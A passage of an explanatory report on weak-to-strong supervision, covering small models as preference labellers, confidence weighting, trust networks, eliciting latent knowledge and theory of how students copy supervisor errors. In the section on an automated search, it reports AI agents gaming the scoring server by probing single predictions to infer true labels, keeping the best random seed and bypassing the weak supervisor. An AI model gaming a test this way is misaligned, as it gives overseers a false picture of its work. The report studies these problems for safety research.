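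The version that answers directly combined such pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged. At first the judged pairs did not help, which the developers attributed to the answers being too similar, since nearly all came from strong models. They fixed this by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. The weak models therefore only had to write reliably bad answers, which is much easier than writing correct ones. Larger models also tend to write longer answers, so a student could learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. For conversational prompts, the developers therefore dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

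Olmo 3's published results provide little evidence about truthfulness because the main evaluation doesn't include TruthfulQA, which leaves PopQA as the closest measure. Preference training raised the direct-answer models' PopQA scores from 16.5 to 20.7 at 7B and from 23.7 to 28.5 at 32B. These gains are larger than any in the Tülu experiments, but they can't be credited to the weak model because strong models helped write the data and a strong model judged it. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, the scores fell to 14.1 at 7B, which is below where that model started, and to 25.0 at 32B. PopQA gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so the fall could mean that the models had lost facts or that they had stopped guessing.

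## Can a small model label which of two answers is better?

In most of the delta learning experiments no model judged the pairs, because the larger model's answer simply counted as the better one. Tao and Li kept the judging step but gave it to OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. Their main students had between 10 and 100 times as many. The crowd workers' labels for helpfulness and harmlessness came from a public dataset, HH-RLHF. After filtering, it held about 100,000 training pairs, which the researchers used as follows:

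1. They split the pairs into two parts, kept the human labels on the first part and hid them on the second.
2. They fine-tuned OPT-125M on the preferred answers in the first part, then trained it on the same pairs with DPO.
3. OPT-125M labelled the second part. For each answer, the researchers measured how far the DPO stage had changed its log-probability, and the answer with the larger change counted as the better one. If DPO had raised one answer by 4 and lowered the other by 1, the first became the chosen answer.
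4. They fine-tuned a larger model on the answers that OPT-125M had chosen, then trained it with DPO on the newly labelled pairs.
5. They trained a second copy of the larger model on the same pairs with the human labels restored.

The 1.3-billion-parameter student reached an average gold reward of 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Mistral-7B, a stronger student, reached 7.90 with OPT-125M's labels and 7.19 with human labels. OPT-125M's labels also produced a better 1.3B student than GPT-4's labels did, but that comparison favoured OPT-125M because it had trained on thousands of the crowd workers' choices, whereas GPT-4 had only a written prompt.

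The evidence that the small model's labels worked as well as human ones is stronger than the evidence that they worked better. Over five random splits of the data, the 1.3B student averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human ones. The reported variances, 0.12 and 0.14, correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35, which is more than twice the gap. GPT-4 also compared the two versions of each of five students on 100 prompts, and each version won about half the time.

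### Why so many wrong labels did so little harm

OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. To find out why these labels still worked, Tao and Li trained the 1.3B student on different subsets and on human labels they had deliberately corrupted.

| Labels used to train the student | Agreement with people | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 2.22 |
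| All human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only OPT-125M's labels that agree with people | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only OPT-125M's labels that contradict people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0% | 1.53 |

Random errors did far more damage than the same number of errors by OPT-125M. The small model errs mainly when the two answers are about equally good, so its mistakes do little harm. When its label matched the human label, the chosen answer's gold reward was on average 2.27 points higher than the rejected answer's. When the labels differed, the model's choice was only 0.36 points worse than the human choice. The disputed pairs were also hard for GPT-4. When asked ten times which answer was better, it gave its more common answer 66% of the time on disputed pairs and 84% on the others.

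When OPT-125M and the crowd workers disagreed, OPT-125M's choice had the higher gold reward 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li conclude that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgement. But the crowd workers' choice had the higher reward more often, and if most disputed pairs are close to ties, choosing at random would do about as well as OPT-125M.

More surprisingly, a student improved after training only on labels that contradict people. Some of the gain probably came from the SFT stage, because even the answers in these pairs scored well above what the untrained student wrote. The randomly reversed labels included errors on clear-cut cases. The student trained on them also went through SFT on answers that people had rejected, and it finished below its starting point.

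### Weighting labels by confidence

If a small labeller mostly errs on close calls, its labels should make better training data when close calls count for less. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The researchers first changed the labeller. When they reproduced Tao and Li's version on HH-RLHF, it matched the human labels only 52.1% of the time, barely better than chance, whereas Tao and Li had reported 60.6%. They replaced the model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score, and trained it directly on the Bradley-Terry formula. Agreement rose to 63.8%, and training took about half as long.

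The difference between the two answers' scores, the margin $m$, then determines how much each pair counts:

$$C = 2\,(\sigma(m) - 0.5)$$

A margin of 0 gives a weight of 0. For a margin of 1, $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and the weight is 0.46. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.91, about eighteen times the weight of 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 0.1. Training multiplies each pair's DPO loss by its weight and is otherwise unchanged.

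In the main test, the labeller trained on 30% of the human labels and then labelled the other 70% of the pairs for the student. For comparison, a second student trained on all the pairs with their original labels. Each score below is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained student's answer above the answer from the same model after SFT alone.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B: all original labels | OPT-1.3B: weighted weak labels | Qwen2.5-7B: all original labels | Qwen2.5-7B: weighted weak labels |
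|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part of HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpful part of HH-RLHF | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both parts together | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weighted weak labels won seven of the eight comparisons. In a separate test, a labeller trained on 20% of the human labels produced a student that scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for full human labelling.

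Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point lead at 20% is no evidence of an advantage. When Afzali and colleagues scored their main students on three separate parts of the test set, the results often varied by two to four points. The paper also reports two different scores, 64.4% and 71.5%, for OPT-1.3B trained on human labels from HH-RLHF. The seven wins in eight are better evidence than any single gap.

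The gains shrink as the student grows. On HH-RLHF, weighted weak labels beat human labels by 9.9 points for a 1.5B Qwen student, 7.3 for 3B, 4.1 for 7B and 1.8 for 14B. At 14B, the weighted labels did slightly worse than the unweighted ones. Afzali and colleagues point out that the score measures improvement over each student's own SFT version, so a stronger student has less room to improve. That may fully explain the shrinking gains, but the benefit for much larger models is still uncertain.

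Increasing the labeller's size from a 0.5B to a 7B Qwen model raised its agreement with human labels only from 62.5% to 65.7%, averaged over three datasets. Adding more human labels brought no clear gain beyond 30% to 40% of the data.

The labeller's training data mattered more than its size. In online training, the labeller compares new answers that the student writes as it learns. A 3B student trained this way reached only 55.1% on HH-RLHF with the weak labeller, but 85.3% with a public reward model that also had only half a billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's new answers, which differed from those the weak labeller had trained on. A small labeller may therefore work well on a fixed collection of pairs but judge poorly during online training, even before the student learns to exploit its mistakes.

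### Better labels for what?

Neither paper tested whether the students made more true statements. The labels mostly recorded which answer people found more helpful, harmless or informative, and reward models scored the students' answers. Afzali and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, whose criteria included honesty, but GPT-4 supplied those labels. A student that beat the "human" baseline on this dataset therefore beat a student trained on GPT-4's judgements, and again only on a reward model's scores.

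The labeller passes on the preferences in its own training labels. When 80% of its training pairs concerned harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, the 7B student scored 1.1 points higher on harmlessness and 3.1 points lower on helpfulness than with an even mixture. Reversing the proportions lowered harmlessness by 4.4 points and raised helpfulness by 3.5. Training on labels from careful fact-checkers might produce a labeller that favours accurate answers, but a small model could also learn only the surface features that tend to accompany accurate answers.

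A good label may have little to do with factual knowledge. In one of Tao and Li's examples, the prompt asks why ladybirds are considered lucky. The crowd workers preferred a long answer with dubious claims about the Middle East, including the use of ladybirds in hand designs. OPT-125M preferred a short answer that begins "I've heard". The short answer is probably the safer choice, but a model this small is unlikely to have detected that the claims in the long one were dubious.

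The labeller can also be wrong when its confidence is high. Afzali and colleagues show a pair of answers about red ant stings to which the labeller gave a weight of 0.96. The chosen answer advises the reader to remove "any stings or hives", but hives are a rash and can't be removed. The weight reflects how strongly the answer resembles those that people preferred in the training data, not the chance that it is true.

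The Tülu experiment suggested that the choice of labeller may matter more for truthfulness than for a student's overall score. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same student, one on a small model's labels and the other on fact-checked labels for the same pairs, then count how many of each copy's statements were true.

### Deciding which weak labels to trust

Two other methods try to identify which labels are likely to be correct. Both were tested on questions with definite answers, so their results measure truth more directly than gold reward does. However, the weak model in these experiments answers questions or judges a single answer instead of comparing two.

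In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the weak model's internal state as well as its output. A language model represents the text it has processed as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers trained a small network to predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of that answer. They trained it on one collection of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to other collections, and kept only the answers it rated most trustworthy. The approach relies on earlier evidence that hidden states can carry signs of an error even when the model confidently gives a wrong answer.

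The effect was largest when the weak model performed poorly. OLMo2-1B averaged 43.1% accuracy across five question sets covering science and everyday reasoning. The table shows how its answers affected a 13B student.

| Training for OLMo2-13B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly selected weak answers | 74.7% |
| Weak answers that two weak models agreed on | 76.7% |
| Weak answers selected by the trust network | 80.9% |
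| Correct answers | 81.2% |

Across eight student models, results with the trust network's selections were statistically indistinguishable from results with correct answers in five cases, better in one and worse in two. The network's advantage was smaller in mathematics. An 8B student's score on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, rose from 18.9% to 26.6% with selected solutions from a model that scored under 5%. But randomly selected solutions from the same model raised it to 26.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the trust network.

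A student trained on the network's labels can match one trained on correct answers even if the labels are less accurate, because the network also changes which questions the student sees. In an experiment with chess puzzles, the network favoured easier ones. A 14B student scored 44.1% after training on the moves the network selected and 39.9% after training on official solutions to randomly selected puzzles. When the researchers kept the network's puzzles but used the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles accounted for most of the advantage.

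A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small set of questions with known answers to estimate the error rate at each trust threshold, then add a margin for the uncertainty of a small sample:

$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the observed error rate among the $n$ labels above the threshold, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds $U$. If 3% of 500 labels are wrong and $\delta$ is 0.05, then $U$ is about 8.5%, which is within a target of 10%. In the paper's own test with that target, the rule kept 16.1% of the weak labels. The guarantee holds for one threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one weakens it.

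The trust network needs some questions with known correct answers, but they don't have to be the ones the student trains on. It also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Free-form answers would be an even harder test, because one paragraph may mix true and false claims.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead drops the weak label when the student is likely to answer correctly without it. The researchers had the student answer questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and marked each attempt right or wrong. They then trained it to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. If the estimate for a new question exceeded 80%, they trained the student on its own answer. Otherwise they trained it on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of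 similar questions.

With a 1.8B model supervising a 14B student, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on science questions, from 0.18 to 0.41 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 0.21 to 0.45 on commonsense reading, compared with ordinary training on all the weak labels. On the yes-or-no questions, a different training loss that doesn't use an estimate of the student's knowledge did almost as well, at 0.40.

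This method addresses the problem raised at the start of the report, that a pair's effect depends on what the student knows. However, the student's estimate of its own knowledge can be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers measured how often the student gave a higher estimate to a question it could answer than to one it could not, which would be 50% by chance. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% for other science questions but only 48% for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Popular misconceptions are another risk, because if the student is confident in a false answer, the method discards the weak label that might have corrected it.

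### Anthropic's automated search

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods. Labels from a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, were used to train a larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

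Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data or examining the student's internal states. They designed and ran experiments, shared findings and code, and submitted predictions to a server that returned their PGR. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, close to that of a student trained on the correct labels. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

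That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on new data. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were tuning their methods on the test set. Some cheated by changing a single prediction and inferring the true label from whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. On mathematics, an agent ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, and on programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, states that the team detected and disqualified the entries that bypassed the supervisor.

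Tests on other tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, and allowed changes only to their settings. The better one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the result of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming, where the student's initial judgements were much weaker.

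The team also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers were more helpful. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had reached 0.78. It treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own judgement:

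1. The untrained strong model compares the two answers under several differently worded prompts, with the answers in both orders. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" give an initial estimate of which is better.
2. A statistical model estimates how reliable the weak labeller is on each kind of pair. It uses the labeller's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
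3. Bayes' rule combines the initial estimate with the weak label to give a new probability that A is better.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its improved judgements then replace the initial estimates, and the process repeats.

Suppose the strong model initially gives A a probability $p$ of being better, the weak labeller marks B, and the labeller is right on such pairs with probability $q$. In a simplified version of the third step, the new probability that A is better is:

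$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

| Strong model's initial probability for A | Weak labeller's reliability | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 31% |
| 52% | 60% | 42% |

In the first row, the strong model's prediction overrides the weak label, which helps if the strong model is right. If its 80% reflects a popular misconception, the method replaces a correct label with a false one and trains the student on it. A label from a more reliable labeller would stand, as in the second row, but the method has to estimate that reliability without any true labels.

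On Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. When the strong model barely favours either answer, the weak label stands, as the third row of the table shows. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. They did not try having it reason first.

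## Does the stronger model learn the truth or the weaker model's beliefs?

A student that trains on a weak model's labels can learn either to answer the questions correctly or to predict what the weak model would say. Both give the same result wherever the weak model is right, so a close fit to the labels doesn't show which one the student has learned.

Suppose a weak labeller marks claims about capital cities as true or false using the rule that the capital is always the largest city. The first four claims below are the training data.

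| Claim | Weak label | Student that reports the truth | Student that predicts the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | True | True |
| Tokyo is the capital of Japan | True | True | True |
| Lyon is the capital of France | False | False | False |
| Osaka is the capital of Japan | False | False | False |
| New claim: Sydney is the capital of Australia | True | False | True |

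Both students match all four training labels and differ only on the fifth claim, which the labeller gets wrong. If the developer adds that claim to the training data with the labeller's answer, the truthful student misses one label in five, while the student that predicts the labeller still misses none. More labels from the same source therefore favour predicting the labeller, unless that is harder to learn than the truth.

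Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its supervisors can't check. The attempt can fail by producing a "human simulator", a model that gives the answer a person would give instead of its own best prediction. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the weak-to-strong experiments, treat honesty as a special case of the problem and offer their set-up as a way to study it.

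### What the first experiments found

Their supervisors and students were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of language questions, which they turned into two-way judgements, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They also tested them on chess puzzles and on choosing between two ChatGPT answers that people had already compared.

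| Task | PGR after ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
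| Choosing between ChatGPT answers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The weakest result is on the task closest to labelling preference data. Later work, including Anthropic's automated search, has improved on it, at least for small open models.

On language questions, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It replaces the weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's own verdict:

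$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, w + \alpha\, \hat{s}$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the weak model gives to "true". The student's verdict $\hat{s}$ is 1 if the student's own probability of "true" is in the upper half of the current batch of examples and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 early in training for the largest students. If the weak model gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and the student's verdict is "true", the target rises from 0.2 to $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the student learns more from its own answer than from the weak model's label.

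Burns and colleagues also measured how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes. On questions with two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor 70% of the time. After ordinary training, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence loss reduced copying further, and in a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its own training labels.

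Copying also increased during training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires true labels.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how this can happen in a simplified image classifier. For example, the weak model might recognise dogs only by their faces, while the student can also learn to recognise tails. The weak model correctly labels pictures that show both, and from these the student learns that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then classify pictures that show only a tail, on which the weak model does no better than chance. With plentiful data, the student reaches almost zero error while still disagreeing with some of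 the weak labels. If training continues until it fits every weak label, its error returns to about the weak model's level.

A student that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on true labels to read the answers from a model's internal state. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on true labels. The classifier was also more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal state, although the student's own answers still reflected some of its supervisor's mistakes.

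In the most direct test of the human-simulator worry, the researchers made the weak supervisor trivially easy to predict by stating its verdict in every prompt and asking what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Good results elsewhere therefore depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate, and labels that reflect common human beliefs may be much easier to imitate.

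### Why a student corrects some errors and copies others

A student can copy a labeller's mistake only if it can distinguish the cases where the labeller makes it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with film reviews. Their labeller is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. It would mislabel a review that praises a film about a horrible crime.

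A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce this rule exactly, mistakes included. A student that represents the meaning of whole reviews will place the mislabelled review close to correctly labelled ones, such as a paraphrase that calls the same film incredible. To copy the mistake, it would have to give opposite answers to nearly identical reviews. Lang and colleagues prove that the student's true error can fall below the labeller's if two conditions hold:

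- Wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property they call *expansion*.
- The student usually gives neighbouring examples the same answer.

To test the theory, they trained a simple classifier on a language model's representations of the reviews. The student's error below is the highest of five runs.

| Reviews | Measured expansion | Rule's error | Highest error the theory allows | Student's error |
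|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but, on balance, corrected none on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, but only after the researchers had used true labels to measure expansion, so a developer without true labels couldn't have made the same prediction.

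Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how much a student improves on its supervisor. They measure error as the average squared difference from the right answer. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the weak labels after training. Their main theorem is:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

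The theorem requires that the student could in principle represent the truth, and that the average of any two functions it could learn is also one it could learn. The second condition holds when training adjusts only a model's final linear layer. In the proof, training picks the learnable function closest to the weak labels. From that function, the directions to the labels and to the truth form at least a right angle, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

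For example, a true claim can be worded in two ways, and the right probability for both is 1. The student recognises them as the same claim and must give both the same probability, but the weak model may give them different probabilities.

| Weak labels for the two wordings | Supervisor's error | Student's answer to both | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
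| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the weak supervisor contradicts itself. The student can't copy the contradiction, so its error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. In the second row, the supervisor's error is just as large but consistent, so the student copies all of it. The supervisor in the third row is more accurate than the one in the first, but it produces a worse student.

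*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for students whose answers depend linearly on their training labels. The student's error depends on the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one example, weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Disagreeing with the supervisor doesn't always help. If the student can't fully represent the truth, it may discard something the supervisor had right. Li and Cai describe two situations that differ only in the true answers, so the weak labels and the trained student are identical. In one, the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. The developer couldn't tell which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data. Comparing several weak models doesn't solve this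 either, because an error they all share doesn't show up as disagreement.

Language models rarely train on squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. DPO's loss has the same form because it treats each pair as a classification of which answer is better. But DPO normally adjusts all of a model's weights, so the averaging condition fails. Mulgund and Pabbaraju weaken that condition by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. The theory explains which errors are likely to pass to a student, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model trained with DPO will improve.

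### Random and systematic errors

The theory implies that two labellers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features for science questions. They compared three kinds of weak label:

- **Errors the student can reproduce.** The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student. The student copied many of its errors and barely outperformed it.
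- **Random errors.** The researchers reversed true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **Both together.** They added random errors to a supervisor's reproducible ones. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

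If 30% of the weaker model's labels are wrong at random, a stronger model that reports the truth matches 70% of them, and no other simple rule matches more. But if the weaker model always names the largest city as the capital, a stronger model that follows the same rule matches every label.

Tao and Li seemed to find the opposite, since randomly reversing labels harmed their student more than a small model's errors did. But the small model erred mostly when two responses were almost equally helpful. Such near-ties were not possible in the science questions, where a proposed answer was either right or wrong. Factual claims are usually more like the science answers, so a labeller whose errors are harmless when it judges helpfulness could still do harm when it judges facts, if its factual errors follow a pattern.

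More data from the same labeller doesn't remove a systematic error. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove this for two common methods. They describe the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering, such as different personas. The weak labels indicate which concept the developer wants, but they are also biased. A method is *consistent* if its answers converge on the right ones as the data grows.

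Training directly on the weak labels is not consistent, because the student learns their bias along with the intended concept. In label refinement, the strong model first rewrites the weak answers, or writes new ones after seeing weak answers as examples, and the student then trains on the results. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed evidence. If it gives a wrong concept a 10% probability, about 10% of the refined answers will come from that concept, however many it writes.

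Somerstep and colleagues propose a third method that is consistent under their assumptions. It sorts the strong model's answers into groups, uses the weak model's answers only to identify the right group, and trains the strong model on that group. This works only if the weak model's biased answers are still closer to the right group than to any other. They also say the method may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

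One experiment compared all three methods by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona with weak answers from four smaller models. The evaluation included a shortened version of TruthfulQA. Direct training on the weak answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but only partly taught it the persona, while the third method preserved its accuracy and taught it the persona. The experiment was small and mainly aimed to change style, but it shows that a stronger model can pick up a weaker model's inaccuracy while learning something unrelated to facts.

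Labels can become even less reliable when the weak model works on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption they tested, a stronger model trained on those labels did worse than the weak one. The same could happen if a small model trained to judge everyday facts labelled answers about medicine.

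### Clean labels on easy questions

Developers could avoid wrong labels by training only on questions the supervisor can answer reliably, hoping the student also becomes truthful on harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Burns and colleagues tested it with correct labels. On several language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, although adding harder examples generally helped.

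The results in chess were less encouraging. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. Training on easy examples helped mainly on problems of similar or moderately greater difficulty.

Correct labels also don't ensure that the student learns to report the truth. In the capital cities example, all four training labels were correct, but they fitted the rule about the largest city just as well as they fitted the truth. *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default*, a post that introduced the GENIES benchmark, similarly argues that many concepts correlate with truthfulness, so a model trained on simple questions such as the capital of Germany may not learn the concept the developer wants. On the benchmark's 15 difficult changes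 of task, the best method beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 8%.

A more recent study suggests that the problem persists. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested easy-to-hard methods alongside methods that use no external labels. They argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are in three ways:

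- No other feature stands out to the model more than truth does. In real data, what people commonly believe or a text's political leaning may stand out more.
- True and false examples are about equally common.
- Every question has an answer that the model can give clearly.

The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these properties. No technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. The first challenge bears most directly on weak supervision, because a student trained on examples in which popular opinion is correct may learn to recognise popular opinion instead of truth. Clean labels help separate truth from popular opinion only if they cover questions on which popular opinion is wrong.

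### When the weak author doesn't know

The weaker model can also lack knowledge without having a false belief. If it has to label every claim, it may mark true claims as false because it doesn't recognise them. If it compares answers, it may prefer "I don't know" to a correct answer that it can't confirm. Both kinds of label could teach the stronger model to leave out correct information it could have given.

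Suppose a dataset has 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims. The weaker model recognises 600 of the true ones and marks everything else false. Its labels are 80% accurate, but all 400 errors are true claims marked false. Suppose also that the stronger model initially recognised 900 of the true claims, including those 600. If it then learned to accept only the claims the weaker model recognises, it would reject 300 true claims that it had previously accepted.

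If asked whether one of those 300 claims is true, the student would wrongly say no. If asked an open question, it might say that it doesn't know. That second answer wouldn't lower its truth score on TruthfulQA, but it would lower its score for informative answers. The student would also be less honest, because it would deny having knowledge that it has.

This kind of error could be easy to learn, because the weak author fails mostly on obscure facts and a large model may well represent internally how obscure a fact is. The confidence loss might help in this example, because it treats half of each batch as true, whereas the weak author marks only 30% of the claims true. But if only a tenth of the claims were true, the same rule would push the student to mark false claims true.

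A simpler remedy is to let the weak author abstain on some examples and leave them out of training. In the film-review experiment, the rule gave no label to reviews in which neither word was more frequent. Lang and colleagues' student never trained on these reviews, but it misclassified at most 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On positive reviews, it did slightly better on those the rule had left unlabeled than on those the rule had labeled.

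Abstaining more often doesn't always help. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of labels the weak model was most confident about. This improved the students when the weak model's labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about under-claiming. Burns and colleagues put all the errors in one set of labels on the questions that the strong model was most confidently right about, which resembles a labeller that doesn't know what its student knows. Results varied widely between this and other error patterns with the same accuracy. But their students, like those of Lang and colleagues, had to choose between two answers and could not reply "I don't know". A direct test would use questions that the student answers reliably and train it to prefer "I don't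 know" wherever a weak author lacks the answer. Researchers could then count how often the student says "I don't know" when it can still pick the right answer from a list.

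## Can smaller models supply the false answers and the fact checks?

A weak model that can't produce the right answer can often still supply a wrong one. For example, Australia has one capital and thousands of other towns, so a model that names a town at random as the capital will almost always be wrong. If the developer provides the correct answer, the model only has to change a detail to make it false. Checking a claim against a document is also easier than judging it from memory.

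But some falsehoods make much better rejected answers than others. Suppose the chosen answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

| Rejected answer | Value for training |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Lima." | Low, because the student would almost never write this anyway |
| "It's Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city!" | Mixed, because the student may learn to be brief or less enthusiastic |
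| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | High, because the error is plausible and only the city differs |

DPO largely cancels the text that the two answers share, so nearly all of the training signal in the last pair comes from the name of the city. The pair is most useful if the student tends to answer "Sydney". A weaker model can easily write such a false answer, but it may not be able to predict which errors a particular student makes.

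In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) tested whether plausible falsehoods make better training material. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to detect false answers, using pairs of correct and fabricated answers from two existing collections, MedHallu and HaluEval. A separate fact-checking model, MiniCheck, estimated how well the source text supported each falsehood. One question was whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a cancer of the upper throat. An ordinary wrong answer, that it has no role, scored 24%, while a fabricated answer, that it plays a critical role in preventing spread in early-stage patients, scored 43% and is harder to recognise as false.

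The researchers dropped falsehoods that scored under 25% and trained on the rest from easiest to hardest. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were false with the share of false answers that were flagged.

| 3B model | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| Falsehoods in random order | 0.694 | 0.631 |
| Falsehoods from easy to hard | 0.759 | 0.753 |

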